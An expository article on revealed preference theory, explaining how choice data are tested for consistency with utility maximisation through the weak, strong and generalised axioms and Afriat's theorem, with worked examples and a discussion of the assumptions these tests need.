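# Whether observed choices can establish that an agent maximises utility

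## Choices, preferences and utility

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that infers people's preferences from their choices. Economists use it to test whether a record of choices could have come from an agent maximising a utility function. They developed it to study shoppers facing prices, and much of its vocabulary reflects this, but the mathematics requires only something that picks from a set of options, so an agent can be a person, a household, a firm or a computer program.

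Choice data are a finite record of what an agent chose and what else it could have chosen each time. The rejected options matter as much as the chosen one, because an economist learns little from a receipt for coffee without knowing whether the café also had tea. The set of options available at one choice is called the menu. For a shopper with a fixed income facing fixed prices, the menu is every bundle of goods the shopper can afford, and economists call this menu a budget set.

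### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A preference relation specifies, for any two options x and y, whether the agent finds x at least as good as y. An agent that finds each at least as good as the other is indifferent between them. An agent that finds x at least as good as y, but not the reverse, strictly prefers x. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), follows the usual practice of defining a preference relation as complete and transitive. Completeness requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

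Completeness excludes gaps in an agent's preferences. Someone has such a gap if they cannot rank a career in law against a career in music, which is different from judging the two careers equally good. Transitivity excludes cycles, such as strictly preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the agent ranks higher. If a canteen customer prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and −7. Any numbers in the same order represent these preferences equally well, because only the order has meaning. The second set therefore does not imply that tea is fifty times as good as coffee, and the size of the gap between coffee and water has no meaning either. Economists call utility in this sense ordinal.

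When the number of options is finite, any complete and transitive preferences can be represented by a utility function. One such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. For the canteen customer, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. No utility function can represent circular preferences, since tea would have to score higher than coffee, coffee higher than water, and water higher than tea. With infinitely many options, even complete and transitive preferences may have no utility function. For example, a shopper might always take the bundle with more bread and consider the wine only to break ties. If the amounts of bread and wine can vary continuously, no utility function represents this shopper's preferences, although they are complete and transitive. Theorists usually add a continuity condition to exclude such cases.

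A utility function rationalises choice data if each chosen option scores at least as high as everything else on its menu. Suppose the canteen's records show that the customer took tea on Monday, when tea, coffee and water were available, and coffee on Tuesday, when only coffee and water were left. Assigning 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water rationalises these choices. If the records covered only Monday, assigning 3 to tea, 1 to coffee and 2 to water would also rationalise them, because choosing tea doesn't show how the customer ranks coffee against water.

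For purchases, the record lists the prices $p^t$ and the chosen bundle $x^t$ at each observation $t$. Dziewulski and colleagues state that a utility function $U$ rationalises such a record if, at every observation and for every bundle $y$,

$$p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot y \quad \text{implies} \quad U(x^t) \ge U(y).$$

The product $p^t \cdot y$ is what bundle $y$ would have cost at the prices the shopper faced. In words, the bundle the shopper bought scores at least as high as any bundle that would have cost the same or less.

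### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "the agent maximises utility" is ambiguous, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between its readings.

The weakest reading, the record claim, is that some utility function rationalises the recorded choices. The record is a finite table. Once it is complete, whether such a function exists is a mathematical question, and the agent's later behaviour cannot change the answer for that table.

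The disposition claim covers more. It holds that a single utility function fits all the choices the agent would make, from every menu in some stated range, including the many menus it will never face. Anyone who uses past choices to predict new ones relies on something like this. The disposition claim implies the record claim for any record drawn from that range, but the implication does not run backwards. If on Wednesday the canteen has only tea and water, and the customer takes water, then no utility function fits all three lunches unless the customer is indifferent among the three drinks. Monday and Tuesday gave no warning of it. (The escape through indifference is a wide one, and it takes extra assumptions to close it.)

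The mechanism claim is that something inside the agent computes utilities and picks the option with the highest utility. The American economist Paul Samuelson, who founded revealed preference theory, used examples from physics to distinguish this claim from the other readings in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970). A ball rolls down a slope as if to minimise a certain integral, and physicists find this description useful, but nobody supposes that the ball deliberates. Samuelson made the same point about a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs. An economist could list ninety-nine separate demand functions, one for each input. But if the firm maximises profit, all ninety-nine follow from a single revenue function, and the economist can predict how purchases of one input will respond to the price of another without having seen that price change. The maximising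 description is therefore simpler and useful for prediction, but it doesn't show whether or how the firm's managers deliberate.

The mechanism claim is also logically independent of the other two. A machine that follows the fixed rule "tea if there is any, otherwise coffee, otherwise water" makes the same choices as one that maximises a utility of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water, but it computes no utility. Conversely, a program might compute a utility for every drink and select the largest, yet misread the menu so often that no utility function rationalises its choices. Asking whether observed choices can establish that an agent maximises utility therefore raises three separate questions, and evidence that settles one may leave the others open.

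### From Samuelson to Varian

Economists first understood utility as a feeling. In *The Road to Rationalization*, the historian of economics Hands traces consumer theory to the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger, among others, built it around individual pleasure and pain, which they treated as quantities. Critics objected that no one could observe such quantities. In the 1930s and 1940s economists dropped the quantities but kept the ranking of options, which is the ordinal utility described above.

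Samuelson thought this reform had stopped halfway. In a 1938 paper, he complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". The newer theory used indifference curves, lines joining bundles that a consumer likes equally well, and assumed that these curves had a particular shape. But if economists could not know utility by introspection, they could hardly know the slope of an indifference curve that way. The alternative to introspection was worse because it was circular. Samuelson recalled in 1970 that economists pressed to define utility ended up replying that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction, which amounts to saying that people do what they do.

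Samuelson addressed this problem by asking which choices utility maximisation rules out. He recalled that the idea came to him during an argument with one of his teachers, Gottfried Haberler, who objected to the shape Samuelson had assumed for indifference curves. Samuelson retorted that if the curves had the opposite shape, the price index numbers in Haberler's own thesis were no good. On reflection, he saw that comparing just two shopping trips, as index numbers do, could refute the hypothesis that the shopper was maximising anything.

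Two purchases can refute the claim that a shopper maximises utility. Suppose that in the first week bread costs 1 and wine costs 2, and a shopper spends 10 on two loaves and four bottles. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper spends 10 on four loaves and two bottles. The second basket would have cost only 8 at the first week's prices, and the first basket would have cost only 8 at the second week's prices. Each basket is therefore revealed preferred to the other, because the shopper chose it when the other was cheaper. Samuelson's rule against this pattern became known as the weak axiom of revealed preference.

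The weak axiom compares choices two at a time, which is enough when there are only two goods. With three or more goods, a shopper can satisfy it for every pair of baskets and still reveal a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Samuelson conjectured that ruling out longer cycles as well would be enough for any number of goods, but he could not prove it and left the conjecture out of the published work. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950. His strong axiom forbids cycles of revealed preference of any length. According to *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), he also showed that this was the strongest test of whether choices are consistent with utility maximisation.

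Both men, however, assumed that the economist could observe a consumer's entire demand function, meaning the bundle the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. They had characterised the disposition claim, but their results required data that nobody has. Sydney Afriat started from a finite list of prices and purchases, which an economist might actually have. He slightly relaxed Houthakker's axiom into what is now called the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), and proved that a finite record satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function rationalises it. He first circulated the result as a Yale discussion paper, *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964), and published it in 1967. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, credit Afriat with the first conditions for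 such data that were both necessary and sufficient.

The move to finite data made the theory usable, but it also changed what a successful test establishes. If a shopper's fifty recorded purchases pass, the record claim holds for those fifty, but the fifty-first could still break the pattern. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, Philip Reny showed in 2015 that the same condition remains necessary and sufficient for an increasing utility function when the record is infinitely long. So for price data, the same standard of consistency can serve for both the record claim and the disposition claim. A finite record falls short of the disposition claim because it leaves out the rest of the shopper's choices.

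Afriat's argument was hard to follow and came into general use only after two further papers. Demuynck and Hjertstrand credit Erwin Diewert, in 1973, and Hal Varian, in 1982, with making the approach clearer and giving complete proofs. Varian also introduced the name GARP and a fast algorithm for checking it, adapted from an existing procedure for tracing every chain in a network of comparisons. After that, anyone with a computer and a table of prices and quantities could run the test. In January 2005, Varian searched the economics and business journals in the JSTOR archive and found 997 articles containing the phrase "revealed preference". Demuynck and Hjertstrand counted another 996 by March 2018.

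Scholars disagree about how much this achieved. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, holds that the line of work from Samuelson to Varian gave empirical meaning to economists' hypothesis of rationality. Hands argues that each change in consumer theory promised to tie it more closely to observation, but that the theory's users never agreed on its empirical content. Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, but the programme he started led to a method for constructing utility functions.

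### Risk and the coherence argument

The canteen customer always knew which drink would arrive, but many choices have uncertain outcomes. The standard theory for these choices is expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the customer can have coffee for certain, or toss a coin for tea or water. With utilities of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water, the coin toss averages 2, and the customer is indifferent. With utilities of 100, 2 and −7, it averages 46.5, and the customer should toss the coin. Both sets of utilities rank the drinks in the same order but give different results for the gamble, so the distances between utilities matter as well as their order. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which expected utility can represent an agent's preferences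 among gambles. Only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale are then arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Some theorists hold that any sufficiently capable agent will come to act as if it were maximising expected utility. Their coherence argument starts from dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in the others. The usual example is an agent that prefers coffee to water, tea to coffee, and water to tea, and will pay a penny for each exchange. If it starts with water and makes all three trades, it ends up with water again and three fewer pennies. It could have kept both the water and the money by refusing to trade. According to the argument, an agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it were maximising expected utility.

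## Testing choices and building a utility function from them

Economists test choice data by searching a list of prices and purchases for a loop like the one in the tea, coffee and water trades. If they find none, they can use the list to calculate a utility function that fits it.

### From a table of costs to a verdict

The economist first calculates what each purchased bundle would have cost at the prices of each purchase. Ten purchases give a table with ten rows and ten columns, with one row for each set of prices and the shopper's spending on the diagonal. The economist then compares each entry with the diagonal entry in its row. If another bundle would have cost the same or less, the shopper could have afforded it, so the bundle bought at those prices is revealed preferred to it. If the other bundle would have cost less, the preference is strict.

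The bread and wine purchases that violated Samuelson's weak axiom fit in a two-by-two table. The bundle (4,2) is four loaves and two bottles, and the prices (2,1) are 2 for bread and 1 for wine.

| Prices | Cost of (4,2) | Cost of (2,4) |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| (1,2) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

Instead of buying (4,2), the shopper could have taken (2,4) and spent the remaining 2 on a little more of both goods. Anyone who would have liked that larger bundle better than (2,4), and still chose (4,2), must rank (4,2) strictly above (2,4). The purchase of (2,4) gives the opposite ranking by the same reasoning, and no utility function can satisfy both. (The argument relies on local non-satiation, the assumption that near every bundle there is another the agent strictly prefers.)

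A second shopper makes three purchases: (5,5) at prices (1,1), (6,2) at (1,2), and (1,4) at (2,1).

| Prices | Cost of (5,5) | Cost of (6,2) | Cost of (1,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 10 (bought) | 8 | 5 |
| (1,2) | 15 | 10 (bought) | 9 |
| (2,1) | 15 | 14 | 6 (bought) |

In the top row both alternatives were cheaper, so the shopper strictly prefers (5,5) to each of them. In the middle row the shopper could not afford (5,5) but chose (6,2) over the cheaper (1,4), and so strictly prefers (6,2) to (1,4). When the shopper bought (1,4), neither of the other bundles was affordable. The record passes because the shopper prefers (5,5) to (6,2) and (6,2) to (1,4), and no choice shows a preference in the opposite direction.

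A loop is easy to see among three purchases, but in a longer record it can run through many. The economist therefore has to add the comparisons that follow from chains. If A is revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A counts as revealed preferred to C. A standard method takes each purchase in turn as B, goes through every pair A and C, and marks A as preferred to C whenever the table already has A preferred to B and B preferred to C. Once every purchase has been used as B, the table contains every comparison that any chain implies.

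One check remains. Write $x^i\,R^*\,x^j$ if some chain of revealed preferences, of any length, leads from purchase $i$ to purchase $j$. The record satisfies the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if, for every pair,

$$x^i\,R^*\,x^j \quad\text{implies}\quad p^j\cdot x^j \le p^j\cdot x^i .$$

So if a chain of revealed preferences leads from $i$ down to $j$, the shopper must not have bought $x^j$ on a day when $x^i$ was strictly cheaper. That purchase would complete a cycle containing a strict preference, and GARP rules out all such cycles.

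The chain method avoids checking every possible loop separately. Fifty purchases can form a loop through all fifty in about $6\times10^{62}$ orders, too many for any computer to check one by one. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, put the number of steps in the chain method at roughly the cube of the number of purchases, which is 125,000 for fifty purchases.

### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

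Dziewulski and colleagues credit Rose (1958) and Banerjee and Murphy (2006) with proving that the weak axiom's pairwise comparisons are enough to test for utility maximisation when there are only two goods. An example with only bread and wine therefore cannot show why longer chains of comparisons are needed.

With three goods, a shopper's choices can satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference but violate the generalised axiom (GARP). Suppose a shopper buys ten kilos of a single vegetable each week. In the first week, carrots cost 2 a kilo, beans 1 and peas 3, and the shopper buys carrots. In the second, carrots cost 3, beans 2 and peas 1, and the shopper buys beans. In the third, carrots cost 1, beans 3 and peas 2, and the shopper buys peas. Each week the shopper spends 20, when ten kilos of one alternative would have cost 10 and ten kilos of the other 30. The choices therefore reveal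 a strict preference for carrots over beans, beans over peas, and peas over carrots, and this cycle violates GARP. The weak axiom still holds because, in any two weeks, one of the bundles bought was unaffordable when the other was bought.

Like GARP, the strong axiom applies to chains of any length, but it is stricter about ties. Suppose bread and wine both cost 1 for two weeks running, and the shopper buys (5,5) and then (6,4). Each bundle costs 10 in both weeks, so each is revealed preferred to the other, though neither strictly. These choices satisfy GARP, since the shopper may be indifferent between the bundles, but they violate the strong axiom, which rules out any cycle among different bundles, strict or not. The strong axiom is therefore the right test for the narrower hypothesis that the shopper has exactly one best bundle for every combination of prices and income.

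De Pascale and Pegon (2026), in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, use a more lenient condition than GARP, forbidding only cycles in which every link is strict. They prove that a record meets this condition exactly when some utility function ranks every strictly cheaper bundle strictly below the purchased one. Their result holds for infinite records and for positive, negative or zero prices. However, the function may rank another bundle above the purchased one when both cost exactly the same, whereas GARP guarantees a function that does not.

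### Menus without prices

The idea of a forbidden cycle does not depend on money. Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, extended it to arbitrary menus, which may contain jobs, holidays or anything else. His test also needs more information about each choice, because the observer must know every option the agent would accept from each menu in the record. A preference relation fits the record if the best options on each menu are exactly those the agent would accept. An accepted option is revealed preferred to everything on its menu, and strictly preferred to anything there that the agent would refuse. Richter's congruence axiom forbids cycles that contain a strict preference, just as GARP does. He proved that a complete and transitive preference relation fits the record exactly when the axiom holds.

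The canteen customer took tea when all three drinks were available and water when only tea and water were left. If each was the only drink the customer would have accepted that day, the first choice reveals a strict preference for tea over water and the second reveals the opposite, so the record violates the congruence axiom. But if the canteen knows only what the customer took, the customer might have accepted any of the available drinks on both days, and indifference again explains both choices.

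Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, identify this as a basic difference between Richter's theorem and Afriat's. Afriat's theorem needs only one choice from each menu. Those choices alone could not rule out utility maximisation, so the theorem also assumes that more of a good is better. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) replaces that assumption with any ranking of obviously better and worse options that the observer fixes in advance. For cash lotteries, the observer might say that one lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum of money, and a better chance of reaching some.

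Their test has four steps. The observer checks that the agent never chose an option that another option on the menu dominated. The observer links each choice to every other choice in the record that was on its menu, or that something on its menu dominates. The observer then uses the stepping-stone method to find cycles of links, and checks that none contains a strict link, meaning that something on a menu strictly dominates the next choice in the cycle. The record passes exactly when some preference relation respects the dominance ranking and fits every choice. If the record covers finitely many menus, and the menus and the dominance ranking meet mild technical conditions, a continuous utility function represents such a preference. The proof shows only that such a function exists. To write one down from purchases, economists use Afriat's construction.

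### Afriat's theorem

Take a finite record in which all prices are positive. Afriat's theorem says that these four statements are either all true or all false:

1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers $U^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$, one of each for every purchase, such that for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$
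$$U^s \le U^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x^s - x^t).$$
4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises the record.

A function is concave if a weighted average of two bundles always scores at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores. For instance, a bundle made of half of A and half of B scores at least the average of A's and B's scores.

The inequalities in the third statement are called the Afriat inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain them by supposing that the shopper already has a smooth, concave utility function. $U^t$ is then the utility of purchase $t$, and $\lambda^t$ is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought that day. At the best affordable bundle, the last penny spent on bread must add as much utility as the last penny spent on wine, since otherwise the shopper would shift money from one to the other.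 The slope of the utility surface at $x^t$ in each good's direction is therefore $\lambda^t$ times that good's price. A concave surface never rises above its tangent planes. The right-hand side of the inequality is the height at $x^s$ of the plane tangent to the surface at $x^t$, so $U^s$, the height of the surface at $x^s$, cannot exceed it.

The proof shows that the statements imply one another in a cycle, and two of the steps are short. Any function described in statement 4 is locally non-satiated, so statement 4 implies statement 1. Statement 1 implies GARP because utility never rises along a chain of revealed preferences and falls at every strict link. If a loop contained a strict link, its starting bundle would have lower utility than itself, which is impossible.

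The hard part is deriving the numbers from GARP. Fostel and colleagues do it by setting purchases aside one at a time. In the simple case, no other purchased bundle costs exactly as much as the day's purchase at that day's prices. Some purchase must then be revealed preferred to no other. If every purchase were revealed preferred to another, following these preferences through finitely many purchases would eventually lead back to an earlier one, forming a cycle that GARP rules out. They set aside the purchase that is revealed preferred to no other, find numbers for the rest, and then add it back. Its utility must be low enough to satisfy the inequalities from all the other purchases, which is always possible. Its multiplier $\lambda$ must be high enough for the other purchases to satisfy the inequalities from it. A large enough multiplier always exists because every other bundle was strictly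 more expensive at the prices on the day of that purchase.

We can apply the procedure to the three purchases that passed the test. We give the top bundle, (5,5), utility 10 and multiplier 1. At prices (1,1), (6,2) cost 2 less than (5,5), so its utility can be at most $10-2=8$, and we set it to 8. At prices (1,2), (5,5) cost 5 more than (6,2), which requires $10\le 8+5\lambda$, so a multiplier of 1 is enough for (6,2). The last bundle, (1,4), cost 5 less than (5,5) at the first prices and 1 less than (6,2) at the second, so its utility can be at most the smaller of $10-5=5$ and $8-1=7$. We set it to 5. At prices (2,1), (5,5) cost 9 more than (1,4) and (6,2) cost 8 more, so a multiplier of 1 works again.

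For the shopper who failed the test, the inequalities have no solution. They require the utility of (2,4) to be at least $2\lambda^1$ below that of (4,2), and the utility of (4,2) to be at least $2\lambda^2$ below that of (2,4). Since both multipliers are positive, each bundle would need a lower utility than the other.

Exact ties complicate the argument, because if a bundle costs the same as the bottom purchase, raising the multiplier doesn't change the inequality between them. Fostel and colleagues point out that Afriat's original proof is correct only when there are no such ties. They handle ties by altering the table of cost differences before setting the bottom purchase aside. If bundle C costs exactly the same as the bottom purchase B at B's prices, the entry for B to C is zero, so for any purchase A, the entries for A to B and B to C add up to just the entry for A to B. They replace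 the entry for A to C with that sum whenever the sum is lower. The smaller table still satisfies GARP, and the numbers that solve it allow B to be added back.

The multipliers allow for a unit of money being worth more to the shopper on one day than on another. Fostel and colleagues draw the record as a network in which each step from one purchase to another carries a cost difference. GARP forbids loops in which no step is positive and at least one is negative. It allows a loop with steps of −10 and +1, but this loop totals −9, and the inequalities can be solved only if no loop has a negative total. Multiplying the second step by 10 raises the total to zero. By Afriat's theorem, any record that satisfies GARP has a set of positive multipliers that removes every negative total at once. For (5,5), (6,2) and (1,4), every loop already has a positive total, the smallest being 3, so multipliers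 of 1 are enough.

With the numbers in hand, the utility function is the lowest of the planes:

$$U(x)=\min_t\left\{U^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\right\}.$$

For the three purchases, with $x$ loaves and $y$ bottles, this works out as

$$U(x,y)=\min(x+y,\;\; x+2y-2,\;\; 2x+y-1).$$

Two checks show that the formula fits the record. At (6,2) the three terms are 8, 8 and 13, so the function gives 8, the number chosen for that bundle. The Afriat inequalities guarantee this match for every purchase, because they require that no other plane pass below $U^t$ at $x^t$. Any bundle the shopper could have afforded when buying (6,2) cost at most 10 at prices (1,2), so $x+2y\le 10$ and the middle term is at most 8. Since the function takes the lowest term, it scores that bundle no higher than 8. The same argument, applied to the other two terms, covers (5,5) and (1,4). Each plane rises as either good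 increases, so the minimum of the planes is continuous, strictly increasing and concave. This proves statement 4 and completes the circle of implications.

### How much of the ranking the data fix

The construction involved free choices. The utility of (6,2) could have been anything up to 8, and 7 would have served. Giving (1,4) a utility of 3 and leaving every multiplier at 1 produces a different function:

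$$V(x,y)=\min(x+y,\;\; x+2y-3,\;\; 2x+y-3).$$

It rationalises the same three purchases. The two functions agree about the bundles the shopper bought but part ways over bundles the shopper never did:

| Bundle | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | 10 | 10 |
| (6,2) | 8 | 7 |
| (1,4) | 5 | 3 |
| (1,6) | 7 | 5 |
| (3,3) | 6 | 6 |

U ranks (1,6) above (3,3), and V ranks them the other way round. The two functions therefore represent different preferences, since the relabelling that ordinal utility permits cannot reverse a ranking. Even if the shopper maximises a utility function, we cannot tell from the record which of these two bundles the shopper prefers.

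Fostel and colleagues warn against "imputing too much meaning" to a function built this way, and give a case in which even the ranking of the purchases is arbitrary. Suppose someone buys (6,1) when bread costs 1 and wine 2, and (1,6) when the prices are swapped. Each purchase costs 8, and the other bundle would have cost 13 at the same prices, so the shopper never rejected one bundle for the other when both were affordable. The Afriat inequalities can then be solved with either bundle given the higher utility. If a record contained a hundred purchases, none of them affordable when any other was made, the economist could put their utilities in any order.

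Collecting more data does not always narrow the possibilities to one set of preferences. De Pascale and Pegon give an example of a record to which no further purchase can be added without creating a cycle of strict preferences, yet utility functions with different indifference curves still fit it.

Some rankings of bundles are the same under every utility function that fits the observed choices. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to recover these rankings and forecast purchases without assuming a particular formula for utility. His method puts bounds around a bundle by identifying which bundles must be worse and which must be better. The data don't determine how the bundles between those bounds compare with it.

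The lower bound comes directly from the test. The bundle (3,3) would have cost 9 on the day the shopper paid 10 for (6,2), so every locally non-satiated utility function that fits the record ranks (3,3) below (6,2). Chains of comparisons extend the bound to bundles the shopper could not have afforded that day. Five and a half bottles of wine and no bread would have cost 11 at that day's prices of (1,2). At prices (2,1), however, they would have cost 5.5, less than the 6 the shopper paid for (1,4). The wine therefore ranks below (1,4), and since (1,4) ranks below (6,2), the wine does too.

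The upper bound relies on concavity as well as the assumption that more is better. Consider (4,3), which the shopper never bought. A blend of 40% of (1,4) and 60% of (6,2) contains 4 loaves and 2.8 bottles. A concave function cannot rank a blend below the worse of the two bundles in it, which here is (1,4), and (4,3) contains more wine than the blend. Every increasing, concave function that fits the record therefore ranks (4,3) above (1,4). An increasing function that isn't concave could reverse this ranking, so the width of the bounds depends on what the economist assumes. Nishimura and colleagues (2016) identify the rankings that hold for every continuous, strictly increasing function that fits the record.

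Forecasts work in the same way. Suppose bread and wine both cost 1 next week and the shopper has 8 to spend. They could afford (6,2), so whatever they buy will be revealed preferred to it. If they buy fewer than two bottles and spend the rest on bread, the new bundle would have cost less than 10 at prices (1,2), when they bought (6,2) for 10. The new purchase would then close a cycle with a strict link. A shopper who keeps maximising the same utility function will therefore buy at least two bottles. The record doesn't support a more precise prediction, because any split of the money from (6,2) to (0,8) would keep the data consistent.

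### Why concavity comes free

Statement 4 is much stronger than statement 1, but the theorem implies that if any locally non-satiated function fits a finite record of purchases at fixed prices, a concave one fits it too. This holds even though concave functions cannot describe some common tastes, such as liking both red wine and white wine but not wanting a glass of the two mixed.

To see why, suppose a shopper prefers both A and B to the bundle M halfway between them. The shopper can reveal a strict preference for A over M only by buying A when M is cheaper. But M costs the average of what A and B cost at the same prices, so if M is cheaper than A, B is cheaper still, and the purchase also reveals a strict preference for A over B. Likewise, buying B when M is cheaper reveals a strict preference for B over A, and a record containing both purchases fails GARP. So no record that passes GARP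 can show that the shopper strictly prefers both A and B to M. As prices change, a shopper with these tastes jumps between A and B without buying anything between them. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that points of this kind are "shrouded in eternal darkness", a phrase that Polisson and Renou later borrowed for their title.

This explains why the ranking can always respect blends. Concavity also restricts the utility numbers, but we can change them while keeping their order. Suppose someone gives (5,5), (6,2) and (1,4) the utilities 10, 4 and 3. These are in the right order, but no concave utility function with these values can explain the shopper's choices. A blend of one sixth of (5,5) and five sixths of (1,4) costs 10 at prices (1,2), the same as (6,2), so the shopper could have bought it instead. Under a concave function, its utility would be at least $\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 10+\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot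 3\approx 4.17$, more than the 4 assigned to (6,2), so buying (6,2) would have been a mistake. Changing the utilities to 10, 8 and 5 keeps the order and removes this problem.

Polisson and Renou show that this remedy is always available when the record of purchases is finite. Each day's prices limit the ratio of the utility gap above a purchase to the gap below it. In this example, the step from (6,2) up to (5,5) may be at most five times the step from (1,4) up to (6,2). A finite record has a tightest limit, and Polisson and Renou satisfy it by choosing utilities whose steps shrink quickly enough towards the top. With infinitely many purchases there may be no tightest limit. Nishimura and colleagues report that Reny's version of the theorem then still supplies a utility function that respects blends in its ranking, but cannot guarantee a concave one. Relabelling is also unavailable in expected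 utility theory, because the gaps between utilities carry meaning there. Polisson and Renou note that choices among gambles can therefore count against concavity.

Satisfying GARP doesn't guarantee a smooth utility function either. A shopper who buys (5,5) at prices (1,1) and again at (1,2) satisfies GARP, but as Dziewulski and colleagues explain, any utility function that fits these choices must have a kink at (5,5).

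Prices that change with the quantity bought can reveal that a shopper dislikes mixed bundles. Suppose the first two loaves and the first two bottles cost 1 each, further loaves cost 2 and further bottles cost 3. With 6 to spend, a shopper buys (4,0). The halfway bundle (2,2) would have cost 4, and (0,4) would have cost 8. The next week the surcharges are swapped, and the shopper buys (0,4). Neither purchase was affordable in the week the other was made, so they form no cycle, and the utility function $x^2+y^2$ rationalises both. But the shopper has revealed a strict preference for both (4,0) and (0,4) over the bundle halfway between them, which no concave utility function can represent.

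*Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) gives a test for such cases and identifies budgets for which GARP alone is enough. These are budgets where any blend of two unaffordable bundles is also unaffordable. Fixed prices meet this condition, and so do bulk discounts, because a blend loses some of the savings from buying a lot of one good. If choices from these budgets satisfy GARP, some preference relation fits them and never ranks a blend below the worse of the two bundles in it, whether the record of choices is finite or infinite.

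## The assumptions that let choices count against utility maximisation

A function that gives every bundle a utility of zero rationalises even the purchases that failed the test, when the shopper bought (4,2) and then (2,4). Each purchase scores at least as high as everything else the shopper could afford, because everything scores zero. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant function rationalises every possible record of purchases, so the hypothesis that an agent maximises some utility function predicts nothing on its own. Choices can count against it only when the economist adds further assumptions.

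### Ruling out indifference

Afriat's theorem excludes constant utility functions by assuming local non-satiation, which means that every bundle has a strictly better one near it. Under this assumption, the shopper who spent 10 on (4,2) when (2,4) was cheaper revealed a strict preference for (4,2). Any bundle within half a loaf and half a bottle of (2,4) would have cost at most 9.50, so the shopper could have afforded a bundle better than (2,4) but chose (4,2) instead. If (2,4) had cost exactly 10, the better bundle nearby might have been too expensive, and the purchase would show only that (4,2) is at least as good as (2,4).

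Local non-satiation is weaker than the assumption that more is always better. Someone who dislikes wine can satisfy local non-satiation, as long as a little more bread or a little less wine would always be an improvement. A shopper who wants exactly two loaves and two bottles violates it, because no nearby bundle is better.

The argument also requires that people can buy goods in any quantity. Suppose a canteen visitor has 3 to spend and wants as many drinks as possible, whether tea or coffee. On Monday tea costs 3 and coffee costs 2, and the visitor buys tea. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the visitor buys coffee. The visitor could afford only one drink each day, so both purchases maximise utility. But the visitor bought each drink when the other was strictly cheaper, which violates GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues report that Matthew Polisson and John Quah solved this problem in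 2013 by adding one divisible good, which the economist need not observe. A visitor who wanted more of that good would have bought the cheaper drink and spent the change on it.

A small price difference can also reveal a strict preference on other menus. If the canteen charges a penny more for tea than for water, a customer who values the penny and still takes the tea must strictly prefer tea to water.

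### Knowing the menu

An economist must also know what the shopper could have bought instead. *Afriat in the Lab*, published by the Tinbergen Institute, reports Varian's 1988 finding that economists can test GARP only if they observe every good and every price. Suppose the bread and wine shopper also bought cheese at 1 a piece, none in the first week and three pieces in the second. At the first week's prices, the second week's full basket would have cost 11. The shopper spent only 10 in the first week and so could not have bought that basket then, which means the violation disappears. An economist who sees only the bread and wine cannot rule out such purchases.

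The agent's beliefs about the menu matter too. A customer who takes water without noticing the tea does not reveal a preference for water over tea. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) lists this "argument from belief" as one of the two objections philosophers of economics most often raise against the theory.

### Changing tastes and dated options

Tastes that change between purchases can also explain any record. Suppose the shopper's utility was (2 × loaves) + bottles in the first week and loaves + (2 × bottles) in the second. Then (4,2) was a best affordable bundle in the first week and (2,4) in the second. The same method works for any single purchase. If each unit of a good adds its price that day to utility, all bundles that use up the budget are equally good, and no affordable bundle is better. An economist who tests a year of purchases together therefore assumes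 that the shopper ranked bundles the same way all year.

The economist Bruce Caldwell argued in 1983 that a violation of the axioms could not refute maximisation, because a change in preferences or information might explain it. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, reply that this depends on how we state the hypothesis. They define a maximiser as an agent whose choices all fit a single ranking of the options, so a change of taste counts as a violation. In their view the more basic problem is deciding what the options are. They describe a diner who chooses beef stew over rice salad on cold days and salad over stew on hot days. The diner seems to reverse their preference if the options are just stew and salad, but one unchanging ranking fits every meal if each option includes the weather.

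If observers can add the weather to an option's description, they can also add the date. Suppose a customer chooses an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple on Tuesday. We can rename the fruit "an apple on Monday", "an orange on Monday" and so on, so that no option appears on more than one menu. Assigning a utility of 1 to every chosen option and 0 to every rejected one then rationalises the record without assuming that the customer was ever indifferent between the two fruits. This works for any sequence of choices, and if we apply it to everything an agent ever does, we get a utility function over whole histories of behaviour.

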